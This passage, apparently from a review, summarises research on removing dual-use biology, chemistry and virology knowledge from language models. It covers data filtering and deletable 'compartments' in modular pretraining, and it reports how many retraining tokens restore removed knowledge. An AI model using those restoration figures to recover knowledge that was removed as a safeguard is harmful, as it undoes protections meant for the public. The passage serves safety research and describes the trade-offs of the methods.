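Chen and colleagues varied how much their filter removed and found that an overly strict filter reduces a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology most. Rathi and Radford's models also lost a little general knowledge of biology along with the medicine. Removing more data doesn't always make the knowledge much harder to restore. When Shilov and colleagues removed only biology articles from a model's training data, restoring its knowledge of biology took 85 million tokens. Also removing articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment raised this by about 8%, to 92 million.

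### Knowledge in a removable part

A developer could avoid some of this loss by training one model for the public and another for vetted scientists, but training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tested a cheaper alternative in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They gave a model a separate compartment for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, and steered most of what it learned about that subject into the compartment. The developer can delete a compartment before releasing an open-weight model, or leave it switched on for vetted users.

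Deleting a compartment worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, including after a small amount of retraining. It worked better than filtering when some of the data was unlabelled. With only half of the training data labelled, filtering left the model with as much sensitive knowledge as an unfiltered model has 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for deleting a compartment. The virology compartment still learned more from unlabelled virology text than the rest of the model did.

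Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used the method in any production Claude model and may never do so. Some hazardous knowledge may be too closely tied to ordinary science for any method to separate the two. In that case, removing a model's knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous would also remove some of its knowledge of vaccines.
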